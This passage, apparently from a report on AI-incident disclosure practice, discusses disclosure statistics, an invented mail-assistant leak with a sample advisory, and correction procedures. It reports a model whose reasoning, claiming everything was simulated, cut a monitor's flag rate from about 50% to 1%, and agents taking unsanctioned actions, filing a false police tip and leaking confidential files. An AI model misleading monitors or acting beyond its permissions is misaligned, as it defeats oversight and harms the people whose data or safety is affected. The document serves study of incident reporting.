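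Another experiment suggests that such a search could miss unsafe behaviour if the reviewing model reads the other model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A company that reports finding nothing should therefore state whether the reviewing model could read the reasoning.

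Anthropic wrote that it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A few weeks later it disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications. Anthropic may count these as less severe, or its search may not have covered them. A reader in September could easily have understood that there was nothing else to find. The statement would have been clearer if it had defined the severity threshold and given the number of milder cases.

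### How much companies disclose

The median of 70 days to disclosure comes from Manifold Security's list of 59 incidents, which covers July 2025 to September 2026. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and IT Brew reports that only 24% fully explained the root cause. Companies did not fully disclose 92% of the "core details" of an agent's set-up, including its instructions and reasoning settings.

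Manifold's security business benefits if companies seem secretive. IT Brew's article doesn't explain how the firm chose the incidents, who graded the disclosures or whether anyone repeated the grading. A detail counts as missing if it was "not entirely revealed", so an agent's instructions count as missing even if the developer quotes half of them and a deployer might learn enough from that half. Bastien Eymery of Manifold says most disclosures contain some information.

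The time from incident to publication varied widely around the median of 70 days. UK AISI published ten days after the first unsanctioned action in its test. Anthropic took at least 91 days for its April incident and more than seven months for the one in January, mostly because it detected both late. The median is therefore weak evidence of how long companies hold back a finding they already have.

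Some of the omissions behind the 12% figure also matter more than others. In July Anthropic described one of its models only as an internal research test model. No customer could use that model, so giving its exact name would have protected nobody. But if a disclosure leaves out the version of a model that is on sale, customers can't tell whether they are running it. Even if Manifold graded too strictly, 12% is so low that many disclosures about models on sale must leave out the version.

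Jack Nelson of Ivanti suggests CVE records as a starting point for these disclosures, though he expects standardisation to be hard. A CVE record identifies the affected product and versions. That would already be an improvement, but a disclosure about an agent also needs to describe the rest of the configuration.

### Publishing the mail assistant's leak

In the invented mail case, the developer releases the corrected model on 22 February 2027, after 3,000 clean runs. The evaluator publishes the details on 24 March, with this advisory at the top:

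> **Some mail assistants may send confidential files to outsiders (MAIL-1, 24 March 2027).** You are at risk if your assistant uses the developer's general model in the release of 15 September 2026, can search files marked confidential, and can send mail to outside addresses without approval. We tested this set-up on 200 office tasks that gave it an opportunity to leak confidential material, and it did so in 9. If your assistant can search but not send, we recommend checking its drafts, because 3 of 200 contained confidential material. We saw no leaks in 200 tasks with text only, or in 200 with the send tool alone. We have not tested other old releases or languages other than English. We recommend switching to the release of 22 February and continuing to hold messages that contain marked files. The new release leaked nothing in 3,000 tasks, but it could still leak in up to one in 1,000.

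A deployer can check each condition against its own assistant in a few minutes. The task description should keep readers from mistaking 4.5% for the share of all office mail that leaks.

The full report contains the configuration the developer received, the first 200 tasks and the scoring program. The evaluator still withholds the colleague's 200 tasks and the names of employees and customers. Anthropic similarly published the transcript of its Mythos 5 incident with light redactions and initially held back those of its other incidents to protect the organisations involved. For a hijacking, the evaluator would also leave out the attack text but name the kind of material that carried it, such as incoming mail.

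Suppose in April a company finds the new release leaking files in German. Customers who relied on the advisory may be exposed, so the evaluator should correct it the same day, without waiting to learn the cause. The dated correction goes at the top of the original page, and the developer sends it to everyone who received the first notice. The old text should remain available so a company can see what it relied on in March.

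A smaller mistake needs only a dated correction. If a reader shows that one of the nine violations was a scoring error, the evaluator changes the figure to 8 of 200 and adds a dated note at the bottom, much as Anthropic did on 3 August when it corrected the name of an evaluation in its July report. The evaluator doesn't need to alert every customer, because nobody has to change a setting.
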